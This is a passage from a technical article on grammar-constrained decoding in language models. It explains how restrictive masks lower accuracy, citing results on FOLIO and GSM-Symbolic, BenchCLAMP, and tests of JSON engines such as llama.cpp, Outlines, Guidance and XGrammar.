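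Nearly all of these failures were outputs that reached the time or token limit, probably because the model almost always writes a space after a name. When the mask forbids that space, the permitted tokens include the equals sign and letters that lengthen the name. If the model gives letters more of the remaining probability, the name can keep growing, much as whitespace does in JSON mode. The loss therefore depends on how much probability the model gives to what the mask forbids, not on how important the forbidden feature seems to a person.

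### What a drop in accuracy reveals about a grammar

The proof also gives a way to detect a faulty mask. If accuracy falls when only the mask changes, the mask must be excluding outputs that the scorer accepts, unless masked generation runs into a time limit. Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, report a case where this check helps. They had 13 models translate problems into logic or equations for a separate solver, and counted an output as wrong if the solver couldn't run it. The table gives accuracy for five of the models, with no examples in the prompt for FOLIO and two for GSM-Symbolic.

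| Model | FOLIO, no mask | FOLIO, mask | GSM-Symbolic, no mask | GSM-Symbolic, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 21% | 18% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 28% | 30% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 51% | 44% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18% | 29% | 57% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40% | 50% | 54% | 49% |

The mask helped greatly where the models had rarely produced output the solver could run. But on GSM-Symbolic, it lowered the scores of several larger models. Qwen2.5 14B lost 19 points, even though the solver could run 99% of its masked outputs.

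The distortion from masking cannot by itself have caused these losses, although Raspanti and colleagues suggest it did, because every correct output that the grammar allows remains at least as probable as it was without the mask. So at least 19 of Qwen2.5 14B's 57 points must have come from outputs that the solver accepted but the grammar forbids, unless some other setting differed between the runs.

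The published grammar is narrow enough to make this plausible. It excludes negative numbers, allows at most six terms in a row, and requires lowercase variable names. The prompt specifies an "equation to solve" in the last field, but the grammar does not permit an equals sign there. Which of these rules mattered is unknown, but checking the model's correct unmasked outputs against the grammar would show it.

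In *BenchCLAMP* (2022), a benchmark for translating sentences into formal representations, masking lowered accuracy in some settings because the grammars were incomplete. They came from the training data and lacked some of the combinations that appeared in the test questions.

General-purpose JSON engines also reject some valid outputs. Geng and colleagues ran four of them on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. The llama.cpp engine rejected valid data in at least one test in 18 categories, Outlines in 16, Guidance in seven and XGrammar in five. XGrammar had the fewest categories with such errors partly because it is permissive, and it accepted invalid data in 38 categories, compared with one for Guidance. These engines have changed since early 2025, but a developer can check a current one by running correct unmasked outputs through it and counting how many it rejects.
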